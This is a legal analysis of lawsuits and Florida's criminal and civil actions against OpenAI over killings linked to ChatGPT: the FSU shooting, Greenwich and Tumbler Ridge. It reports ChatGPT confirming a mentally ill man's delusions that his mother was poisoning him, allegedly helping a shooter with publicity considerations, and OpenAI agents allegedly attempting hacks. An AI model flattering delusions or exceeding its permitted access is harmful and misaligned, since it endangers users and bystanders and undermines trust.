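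OpenAI could also argue that Ikner misused ChatGPT. It made a similar argument in the Raine case, according to the news report *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* argues that Ikner used ChatGPT as OpenAI intended, by asking it questions, though for a malicious purpose that OpenAI knew was possible. Misuse is a weak defense when the maker could foresee it, and chatbot companies test extensively for ways people might misuse their models.

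Florida law is more favorable to the plaintiffs on whether bystanders may sue. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Company* (1976), a reversing road grader had run over a woman who was neither its buyer nor its driver. The state's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could be strictly liable to people like her. Chabba never used ChatGPT in connection with the shooting, but under *West* that does not bar a strict liability claim. OpenAI might reply that the grader itself struck the woman, while ChatGPT did not physically injure anyone, but that argument concerns causation rather than whether bystanders may sue.

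### Free speech

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as government censorship, because a court that orders a speaker to pay damages is using the power of the state. OpenAI apparently argues that it cannot be liable for words the Constitution protects. If the argument succeeds, it could defeat most of the claims even if Florida law would otherwise allow them.

*Garcia* is the closest precedent. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, and Conway refused to dismiss the case on that basis, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reported. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to films and video games, but she found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model counted as speech.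 She accepted, however, that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

Conway ruled only that the company had not yet shown that chatbots' words are protected, not that they are unprotected. Headlines often made the ruling sound more final, but AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) correctly added "at least for now". In July 2025 she denied the company's request for permission to appeal immediately, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a guide to the litigation. The parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Conway sits in another federal district, and judges in Tallahassee do not have to follow her ruling.

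The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, disagreed with Conway. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), it supported the company's request to appeal and argued that words assembled by a machine are still speech, because people make choices about what the machine will say and other people ask for the words and read them. FIRE also warned that the threat of civil liability can suppress speech just as regulation can.

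FIRE has the stronger argument here. It would be odd if the government could ban ChatGPT from criticizing the president on the ground that nobody had spoken. But OpenAI could still lose, because people can be liable for speech, for example when they defraud or defame someone. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, noted that the Tumbler Ridge suits could give American courts a chance to decide definitively whether chatbot conversations are protected. Even if courts decide that they are, they would still face the harder question of which conversations can lead to liability.

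Two cases from the 1990s bear on that question. The better known is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a hired killer murdered a woman, her disabled son and his nurse in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued the book's publisher, Paladin. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect detailed instructions for murder from a claim of aiding and abetting. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

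Plaintiffs suing AI companies favor the *Hit Man* case, but the decision depended on an unusual concession. The publisher agreed, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew that they would. The court suggested that the result might be different if a publisher could merely foresee that someone might misuse its information. OpenAI has not conceded such intent or knowledge, and most of ChatGPT's answers to Ikner look more like encyclopedia entries than like *Hit Man*.

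*Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine* (1992) may be more important in Tallahassee because it is a binding decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta. The magazine ran a "Gun for Hire" advertisement by a self-described mercenary. A man used it to hire killers, who murdered his business partner. The victim's sons sued, and the court upheld an award of more than $4 million. It held that a publisher may be liable for negligence, even if it intended no harm, when an advertisement on its face makes a clear and unreasonable danger to the public obvious.

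Joshi could meet that standard much more easily than the one in *Rice*. But the court also stressed that the magazine had no duty to investigate its advertisers, and the Constitution gives advertisements less protection than most other speech. To use *Braun*, Joshi would have to persuade a judge that the ruling extends beyond advertising, and that "on its face" includes the conversation in which an answer appears.

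If only the answer counts, OpenAI wins both Anna's and Ben's cases, since a student union's hours are harmless in themselves. If the rest of the conversation counts too, Ben's victims have an argument. Free speech law often considers context. A map of a bank's vault, for example, means something different in a getaway car than in an architect's office. But it usually matters whether the speaker understood the context, so the free speech question also depends on what OpenAI knew.

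Claims about warnings may be the least vulnerable to the First Amendment, because a duty to pass on Ben's messages to a human reviewer would not restrict what ChatGPT could say. Such a duty would raise other problems, including privacy, and could discourage users from asking about sensitive subjects, but that burden on speech would be different and probably smaller. However, Florida law is least likely to recognize a duty for these claims.

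### Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about his neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover information that the service is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing.

Law360's summaries of the motion and the widow's reply do not mention Section 230, so it is not clear whether OpenAI is using it in the FSU cases. In 2023, when a senator asked Altman whether Section 230 applied to OpenAI's product, he answered, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," as Semafor recounted. But OpenAI argued in the Raine case that Section 230 blocked the family's claims, according to the same news report that described its misuse defense. This may not mean much, because companies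 often plead every available defense at that stage to avoid losing the right to use it later.

Joshi's lawyers answered the defense in advance, though their complaint repeatedly cites the law as "section 203". They argue that the law should not apply because ChatGPT actively converses, reasons and analyzes instead of passively storing what other people write, and because OpenAI is responsible for the information it uses to train ChatGPT. The first argument is good, but the second is clumsy because other people wrote most of that training material, which OpenAI would want to emphasize.

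OpenAI could argue that Section 230 protects it because ChatGPT only rearranges what others have written, in response to what the user has typed. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from web pages. But ChatGPT composes new replies, and nobody else wrote the forecast of how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. During arguments in another case in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content an AI system generates. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said the same. None of these statements binds a court, but it is hard to find a persuasive reading of the statute under which someone else provided ChatGPT's sentences.

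The defense is also in tension with the First Amendment argument, because OpenAI would be telling the judge both that ChatGPT's answers are the company's own speech and that they are other people's information. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a newspaper's choice of letters to print is its own expression even though readers wrote them. But the more OpenAI stresses its part in shaping the answers, the weaker its claim that it had no part in creating them.

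Section 230 protection depends on who created the answer, so the result is the same for Ben, who had been asking about shootings, and Anna, who had not. If another student had told them on an internet forum when the union was busy, the forum would be protected in both cases, however alarming Ben's earlier posts were. If ChatGPT had displayed a passage from FSU's website with a link to it, OpenAI would have a respectable argument for protection. If ChatGPT wrote the answer itself, OpenAI probably has no such argument and would have to defend the case on duty, causation and free speech.

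## Florida's criminal investigation and civil suit against OpenAI

On April 9, 2026, three days after the Morales family's lawyers announced their suit, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI. He made it a criminal investigation on April 21, and on June 1 he sued the company and Sam Altman in state court. The criminal investigation concerns the FSU shooting, while the civil suit is mostly about OpenAI's advertising and ChatGPT's effects on children.

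### The subpoenas

The Office of Statewide Prosecution, a branch of the attorney general's office, is running the criminal investigation. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and its policies on cooperating with the police, including reporting crimes that have not happened yet. The subpoena covers the period from March 1, 2024, the month the chat records begin, to April 17, 2026, a year after the shooting. OpenAI must give the date of every change to these documents, so prosecutors could see which rules applied to Ikner's messages and how the company later changed those rules.

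The prosecutors also asked for OpenAI's public statements about the shooting, a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT, and charts of the company's management on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting. Prosecutors need the charts to know who was in charge of what, because a company can commit a crime only through people.

Surprisingly, the published list does not include records of how OpenAI handled Ikner's account, such as whether software flagged his messages or an employee read them. It also leaves out the safety tests OpenAI ran on its models. Prosecutors may have asked for this material later, but the policies on the list show only what employees were supposed to do.

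OpenAI has said that it was not responsible for the shooting and is cooperating with the investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

### "If ChatGPT were a person"

When Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation, he said "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He was relying on section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, which makes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime as guilty as the person who commits it. For example, a driver who waits outside a bank to help robbers escape is guilty of the robbery.

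The Florida Attorney General's Office summarized this law in its announcement but did not mention intent, which is the hardest part to prove. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, the defendant must have had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have done or said something that was meant to encourage, assist or advise the criminal, and that did so. The state's Supreme Court described the law similarly in *Staten v. State* (1988), a case about a getaway driver.

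Prosecutors could meet part of the first requirement. Words can be enough, and prosecutors would not have to show that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT. That makes their task easier than the families', who must prove that ChatGPT's answers made a difference. The answer about the student union's busiest hours could count as assistance if Ikner used it, even if he could have found the hours elsewhere. But the act must also be meant to help the crime, so the two requirements overlap.

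To test Uthmeier's claim, suppose Ikner had sent the same messages to Carl, a friend who knows about guns and often eats at the student union. Suppose Carl had answered all of them, from the questions about haircuts in 2024 to the one about the shotgun's safety at 11:54 on the morning of the shooting. The police would certainly have questioned Carl afterward, and a prosecutor might even have persuaded a grand jury to indict him.

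To convict Carl of murder as an aider, however, a jury would have to find beyond a reasonable doubt that he intended the shooting to happen. His lawyer would point out that Ikner apparently never told him about a plan. If Carl had guessed what was coming and kept answering because he did not care whether people died, he would have behaved appallingly, but he would not have intended their deaths.

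Courts sometimes infer intent from knowledge. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court held that a man who ran a telephone answering service did not join a conspiracy by knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes, because he had no special stake in their business. But the court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough to show intent when a supplier helps with a very serious crime. That remark does not bind a Florida court, and it would help prosecutors only if they could show that Carl knew about the shooting in advance.

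Uthmeier's claim is therefore an exaggeration, at least judging by the messages that journalists and plaintiffs have published. A person who gave those answers would be a suspect and might face charges, but would probably not be guilty of murder.

The comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that ChatGPT is not a person and cannot be a defendant. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accepted that AI can do things that would be crimes if a person did them, sometimes without any human who is clearly to blame. But they concluded that lawmakers would do better to make modest changes to the criminal and civil law that applies to people and companies than to make it possible to convict AI systems. Uthmeier is investigating OpenAI rather than ChatGPT, so he needs to show the company's intent.

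### Proving a company's intent

Florida's statutes generally count a corporation as a person, so prosecutors can charge one with a crime. American courts usually judge a company's intent by that of its employees. The US Supreme Court approved this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), which upheld a railroad's conviction over illegal discounts its staff had given a sugar company. Under the federal rule, an employee's crime is also the company's if he committed it in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some states require that a senior manager took part in the crime or approved it, and OpenAI would surely argue for that stricter rule.

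Under either rule, somebody at OpenAI must have had the intent. Prosecutors could try to combine what different people knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. But knowledge is easier to combine than intent. If one engineer knew that ChatGPT answered questions about guns, and another knew that some of its users were violent, together they would have known of a general risk, but neither would have wanted anyone to attack FSU.

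To convict OpenAI of aiding murder, prosecutors would need evidence such as a message showing that an employee understood what Ikner was planning and wanted him to succeed. Such a message is very unlikely to exist. A record that a reviewer read Ikner's conversations and carelessly closed the file would badly embarrass the company, but it would not prove that the reviewer wanted Ikner to succeed.

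Manslaughter is a more realistic charge. In Florida it includes causing a death by "culpable negligence", which means reckless disregard for human life and does not require intent to kill. The most useful evidence would be records showing that managers knew ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks, had a workable way to stop it, and chose not to. The civil complaint contains a weak version of this evidence. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes if a user's request was unsafe, and the state treats this as proof that the company has known of the danger for years. The report does prove that OpenAI knew of a risk, but the company disclosed that risk publicly and said it was working to reduce it, which reckless companies don't usually do. Prosecutors would also have to persuade a jury that OpenAI's recklessness caused the deaths,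 even though another person allegedly chose to fire the shots.

Florida prosecutors have charged a company with murder before. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Everglades, killing 110 people. The fire started among oxygen generators that the maintenance company SabreTech had improperly prepared for shipping. Prosecutors in Miami charged SabreTech in 1999 with 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 of manslaughter. Third-degree murder covers some deaths that occur during another felony and does not require intent to kill. SabreTech pleaded no contest to one hazardous waste charge, and prosecutors dropped the rest. To use the same theory against OpenAI, Uthmeier would have to identify another felony that the company committed, which he does not seem to have done.

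His office may also have to defend its authority to bring the case. Florida law generally limits statewide prosecutors to crimes that affect more than one judicial circuit, and the shooting took place in only one. The office could argue that OpenAI's conduct affected the whole state, or leave the charges to Jack Campbell, who is prosecuting Ikner. A first-degree murder charge would require a grand jury indictment.

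In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a new law that would impose criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). The proposal suggests that he has doubts about the existing law, though prosecutors often want a clearer statute even when they have one that might work. The new penalties could not apply to the FSU shooting, because the Constitution forbids states from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it took place.

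As of early December 2026, no criminal charges against OpenAI or its employees had been reported. The investigation was still under way on September 8, according to *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026).

### The civil complaint

The state filed its civil suit in Highlands County, in rural central Florida. The 83-page *Complaint* names Altman and five OpenAI companies as defendants. The state brought four of its ten counts under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, its main consumer-protection law. In those counts, it accuses the defendants of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and of collecting personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

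Altman is a defendant in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. The state alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. The state also devotes about eight pages to his career, going back to Loopt, a phone app company whose employees allegedly tried twice to remove him. Most of this material comes from an article in The New Yorker. It may persuade readers that Altman is untrustworthy, but it has little to do with what Floridians read about ChatGPT. Florida courts have held that an individual can be liable under the consumer law if he took a direct part in the practice, so evidence about Altman's decisions on ChatGPT will matter much more than his time at Loopt.

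The FSU shooting takes up roughly two pages of the state's suit. The state alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner that his Glock was designed to be "quick to use under stress" and that he should keep his finger off the trigger until he was ready to shoot. The trigger advice is standard firearm safety. An exchange about publicity is more damaging. According to the state, ChatGPT told Ikner that an attack with fewer victims could still attract national coverage if it took place at a major college or the gunman was a student there. Ikner was a student at a major college, and ChatGPT had already discussed FSU with him.

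The state's prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs themselves by April, but the *Complaint* cites the earlier complaint by Tiru Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, for nearly every exchange with Ikner that it quotes. The state's lawyers may have wanted to keep the criminal evidence separate, or copying what Joshi had published may have been quicker. These two pages add very little to what was already known about the shooting.

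They also probably contain a mistake. The state alleges that, minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate the Glock, but according to news accounts of the chat records, Ikner's question at 11:54 was about the shotgun. In another passage, the state lists five people who used GPT-4o with terrible results, but Ikner is not among them. The state therefore has not directly connected the shooting to its allegation that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, although he probably used that model.

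Much of the rest of the suit concerns harms unrelated to shootings. The state complains about lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, bad tax advice, and students who could not remember passages they had just written with the chatbot's help. It also discusses other deaths, including those of two graduate students at the University of South Florida in 2026. The man accused of killing them allegedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies.

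The state wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the consumer law. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court found 20,000 such children and counted one willful violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, a small sum for a company the state values at more than $850 billion. OpenAI may have more to fear from the state's request for permanent orders restricting how it collects children's data and describes ChatGPT's risks. At a news conference reported in Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, Uthmeier said he wanted OpenAI to pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program".

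### Why the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death

Suppose a company advertises a child's car seat as crash-tested when the seat has never been tested, and no child has been hurt yet. Nobody could sue for an injury, but the state could still sue over the advertisement, because a consumer-protection law is meant to stop the deception before someone relies on the seat in a crash.

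The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT. Under the Florida consumer law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to his detriment. The *Complaint* cites, for example, OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To win on the basis of that statement, the state would have to show that it was misleading and, for penalties, that OpenAI knew or should have known this. The test for an unfair practice depends more on harm. The practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. But the state can meet this test with evidence about ChatGPT's users in general, without proving what would have happened at FSU if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

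*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a commentary by the privacy group EPIC, correctly notes that consumer-protection laws have no exemption for AI. This gives the state an advantage over the families, who must first show that OpenAI owed them a duty or that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's free speech defense is also weaker against the state's advertising claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The defense would be stronger against the state's complaint that ChatGPT deceives people by saying "I", because that complaint concerns the chatbot's own words.

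But the consumer law does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so neither the state nor the Morales family can use it to recover money for the deaths at FSU. This helps explain why the state added claims like negligence and defective design. Like a private plaintiff, the state must prove for those claims that OpenAI caused the harm. It may also have to explain why the state, rather than the injured people, should collect the damages.

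The public nuisance claim is even riskier. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued gun manufacturers and asked a judge to make them redesign their products. A Florida appeals court rejected the suit, partly because it saw the request as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI can argue that Florida is trying to regulate AI the same way. Uthmeier can reply that the county was trying to do the legislature's job, while he is enforcing laws that the legislature passed. That reply works well for the consumer law but less well for nuisance, which is so vaguely defined that it could cover almost anything that harms the public.

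### The dispute over the court and the request for an injunction

In its first court response, OpenAI moved the suit to federal court in Fort Pierce, where the case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The company argued that the case raised a federal question because the state had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires parental consent before a website collects data from children under 13.

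The state's lawyers had anticipated this. They wrote in the complaint that they were making no federal claims and cited the children's privacy law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law. On July 10 they asked Cannon to return the case and make OpenAI pay their costs, WQCS reported. In September the federal court sent the suit back to Highlands County, finding that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on the violation of a federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, after a dispute that had taken up most of the summer.

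On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. The state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless they have independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). This is narrower than the complete ban implied by the headline *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The state also wants to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

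This goes well beyond the suit filed in June, in which the state did not specifically ask the court to stop the development of new models. The state also cited different evidence, according to Stan, namely incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. These included a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and attempts to hack US government websites. The incidents are serious, but a judge could learn little from them about the GPT-4o of April 2025, which answered questions in a chat window.

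The state's lawyers argued that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can support regulation that applies to all its competitors and still object to an order against itself alone. A judge in one Florida county may also hesitate to supervise how a California company builds models for users worldwide. The requests about children and advertising have a better chance because they are closer to what the consumer law covers and affect people in Florida. No ruling on the motion had been reported as of early December 2026.

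### Help for the families

Documents from the criminal investigation could help the private plaintiffs, but probably not soon. Florida's public records law exempts records of active criminal investigations. If prosecutors close the case without charges, much of the material could become public, although OpenAI would try to protect trade secrets. If they file charges, the evidence would probably become public the way Ikner's chat records did.

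If their suits reach discovery, the families can ask OpenAI directly for everything it already gave the state, and the company could hardly argue that those records are too difficult to find. But the suits may be dismissed first. In October 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss three of the suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

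The state's suit also raises the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, and Uthmeier's lawyers could help the families on this point even if they find no new documents. The federal judges in Tallahassee have to apply Florida law as Florida's courts interpret it. They would not have to follow a trial judge in Highlands County, but they would normally follow a Florida appeals court, and the state's case could produce the first such decision about a chatbot. An appeals court ruling against the state would carry the same weight and could hurt the families' case.

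A criminal conviction would help the families most, because OpenAI probably could not deny in a civil case what prosecutors had already proved. A settlement with the state would be much less useful, because companies usually settle without admitting fault and any penalties would go to the state.

The criminal investigation may also delay the private suits. OpenAI's employees could refuse to testify if their answers might incriminate them, and the company could ask a judge to pause a civil case until prosecutors finish. There is little reason to expect the state to release OpenAI's internal records before the Morales family's deadline in April 2027.

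## Two other killings blamed on ChatGPT: Greenwich and Tumbler Ridge

Besides the suits over the FSU shooting, other lawsuits also blame OpenAI for killings. In August 2025 a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother after months of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed that she was spying on him. In February 2026 an 18-year-old attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months after OpenAI flagged and closed her account. The Greenwich plaintiffs rely on what ChatGPT told the killer, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI already knew about the attacker. The FSU plaintiffs have weaker evidence on both points.

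### Greenwich

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, was a former technology worker whose mental health had been declining since 2018, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate. By 2025 he was living with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o. On August 5, police say, he beat and strangled her and then killed himself.

Some of the conversations are public because Soelberg posted hours of YouTube videos of himself scrolling through them. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and had a divine purpose. It agreed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

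The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg, who was mentally ill, that his suspicions were true. When he mentioned one, GPT-4o, which allegedly had a strong tendency to please its users, would confirm it. ChatGPT could also draw on earlier conversations, so a belief it had confirmed one week could become the basis for a worse one the next. It also allegedly told him that he could trust nobody else, which made him less likely to listen to anyone who might have disagreed.

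An exchange that Hagens Berman published suggests that ChatGPT sometimes did more than agree with Soelberg. He wrote that he had kept resisting its claims that he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. ChatGPT replied that only one in a thousand people walking down a street would stop and see the hidden pattern, and that he was that person.

Sycophancy explains the Greenwich case much better than it explains the FSU shooting. Soelberg kept stating beliefs for ChatGPT to confirm, while most of Ikner's published questions about guns and shootings asked for information. The plaintiffs also make nearly opposite complaints about ChatGPT's memory. In Greenwich, it allegedly used its memory to build on Soelberg's old delusions, while in Florida it allegedly failed to use what it had stored.

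The Greenwich case has weaknesses too. Soelberg's illness began years before ChatGPT existed, so OpenAI can argue that he might have killed his mother anyway. The public chats also contain no discussion of his killing her or himself. Her estate says OpenAI has refused to provide the full chat history. The full history may be more damaging to OpenAI, or it may show that ChatGPT advised him to see a doctor.

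Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued in a California state court in San Francisco on December 11, 2025. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* lists OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft and unnamed OpenAI employees and investors as defendants. According to Collins and colleagues, it was the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. The Morales family's lawyers would likewise need to accuse investors of something they did if they wanted to sue them as part of ChatGPT's "ownership structure".

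The bank also alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to challenge false premises, and to keep a conversation going even when it involved "imminent real-world harm". If OpenAI's records confirm this, the Florida plaintiffs could use it too, since Ikner probably used the same model. When the bank sued, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognize distress, but it did not respond to the substance of the allegations.

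### The ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI*

Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, also sued OpenAI over the same months of conversations, in federal court in San Francisco on December 29, 2025. Her case is mainly about whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide, while the bank's is about whether it contributed to his mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026).

In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the state court was already hearing the bank's case. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Federal courts normally have to hear cases that properly come before them, but the doctrine lets them step aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is dealing with substantially the same dispute.

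Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that there was "substantial doubt" whether the state case would resolve the federal one. A finding that GPT-4o led Soelberg to kill his mother by encouraging paranoia would not necessarily mean that it led to his suicide by encouraging self-harm. The failure-to-warn claims could also differ, because they depend on which risk OpenAI knew about.

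If two passengers in the same crash sued the carmaker, one over a seat belt and the other over an airbag, a verdict on the seat belt would not decide the airbag claim. The second passenger should not have to wait for it. Seeborg also noted that federal courts often hear negligence and product liability claims about new technology, and he accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law".

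Hagens Berman's page on the case lists the result as "Motion to Dismiss Denied (In Full or in Part)", which is easy to misread as a ruling that the claims are legally sound. Seeborg decided only that the federal case could go ahead alongside the state one. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the First Amendment protects its answers. OpenAI could still raise all of these objections, and no ruling on them in the Lyons case had been reported as of early December 2026. (The firm also lists William Orrick as the assigned judge. The case may have moved to him later, but the April ruling is Seeborg's, and Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) names Seeborg as the judge.)

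The ruling therefore gives the FSU plaintiffs little direct help. Part of Seeborg's reasoning may hurt them, because he treated the risk that users will harm themselves as possibly different from the risk that they will harm others. Many of the earlier suits against OpenAI concern suicides. If judges in Florida make the same distinction, proof that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous for suicidal users would not show that it knew one of them might attack other people.

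The ruling could matter more if the Morales family sues in a Florida state court, which it might have to do to include Ikner as a defendant. OpenAI could then ask the federal judges in Tallahassee to pause the four existing suits, and the plaintiffs could cite Seeborg's ruling to oppose the request. His reasoning would apply less directly, since all the FSU suits concern harm to other people in a single attack. But the suits have different plaintiffs, and federal courts rarely pause their cases in favor of state ones.

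The bank's case may move slowly. A February order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), groups ChatGPT suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco so that one judge can handle the questions they share. The bank's suit raises some of the same questions, so that judge may hear it too. KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (December 1, 2026) that families with suits in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

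### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the school in Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students and a staff member before killing herself. Dupré reported 27 wounded. One of them, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, survived with catastrophic injuries.

In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to the complaint filed for Gebala. The plaintiffs allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team then read the conversations, concluded that she posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.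 OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the account but did not alert the police, and Altman apologized to the town in April 2026 for not doing so. The company has since changed its rules for police referrals.

The main factual dispute is about who made the decision and why. The plaintiffs in the first suits alleged that OpenAI's leaders had overruled the safety team. In September, other plaintiffs blamed Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a complaint by Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher, who alleges that Lehane or one of his subordinates made the decision and that Altman approved it. But Rushlow makes this allegation "on information and belief", so her lawyers may not have direct evidence for it.

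Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in "our original referral decision". He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. The phrase "referral decision" implies that OpenAI considered calling the police, and in his published remarks Kwon did not deny that investigators had recommended it. Dupré, citing The Wall Street Journal, also describes an internal debate after which OpenAI's leaders decided not to alert the authorities. There is therefore fairly good evidence that somebody at OpenAI wanted to call the police, but not that a public relations executive prevented it.

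The law firm behind the suits sometimes overstates its case. Edelson PC (2026) says the complaints allege that OpenAI "knew about the shooting eight months in advance". OpenAI had found Van Rootselaar's conversations alarming enough to ban her, but there is no public evidence that by June 2025 she had named the school, chosen a date or even decided to attack.

It is also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. They would have had eight months to visit Van Rootselaar, speak to her family and check whether she could get guns. But they might have found no crime and closed the file. The plaintiffs will have to prove what the police would probably have done, but they can at least point to a definite moment when OpenAI could have called.

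### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Seven victims or their families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on April 29, 2026. Their claims include negligence, aiding and abetting, and product liability. Another 30 people sued in the same court on September 2, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

The new plaintiffs include students, teachers and a principal. CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) describes a teacher who shielded children with her body and a teenager whose classmates armed themselves with kitchen knives. Many of the plaintiffs seem to be suing over what they went through rather than a gunshot wound. A similar wave of suits over the FSU shooting is less likely, because Florida law generally does not compensate people for emotional distress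 caused by negligence unless they also suffered a physical impact.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the 30 new suits. He said the company had walked away from mediation and called this inexcusable and disgraceful, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI would continue to engage with the litigation in good faith.

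OpenAI soon asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that they belong in British Columbia because they raise questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). At a trial, OpenAI might argue that all four share the blame. It also argued that the province's interest in the shooting far outweighs California's.

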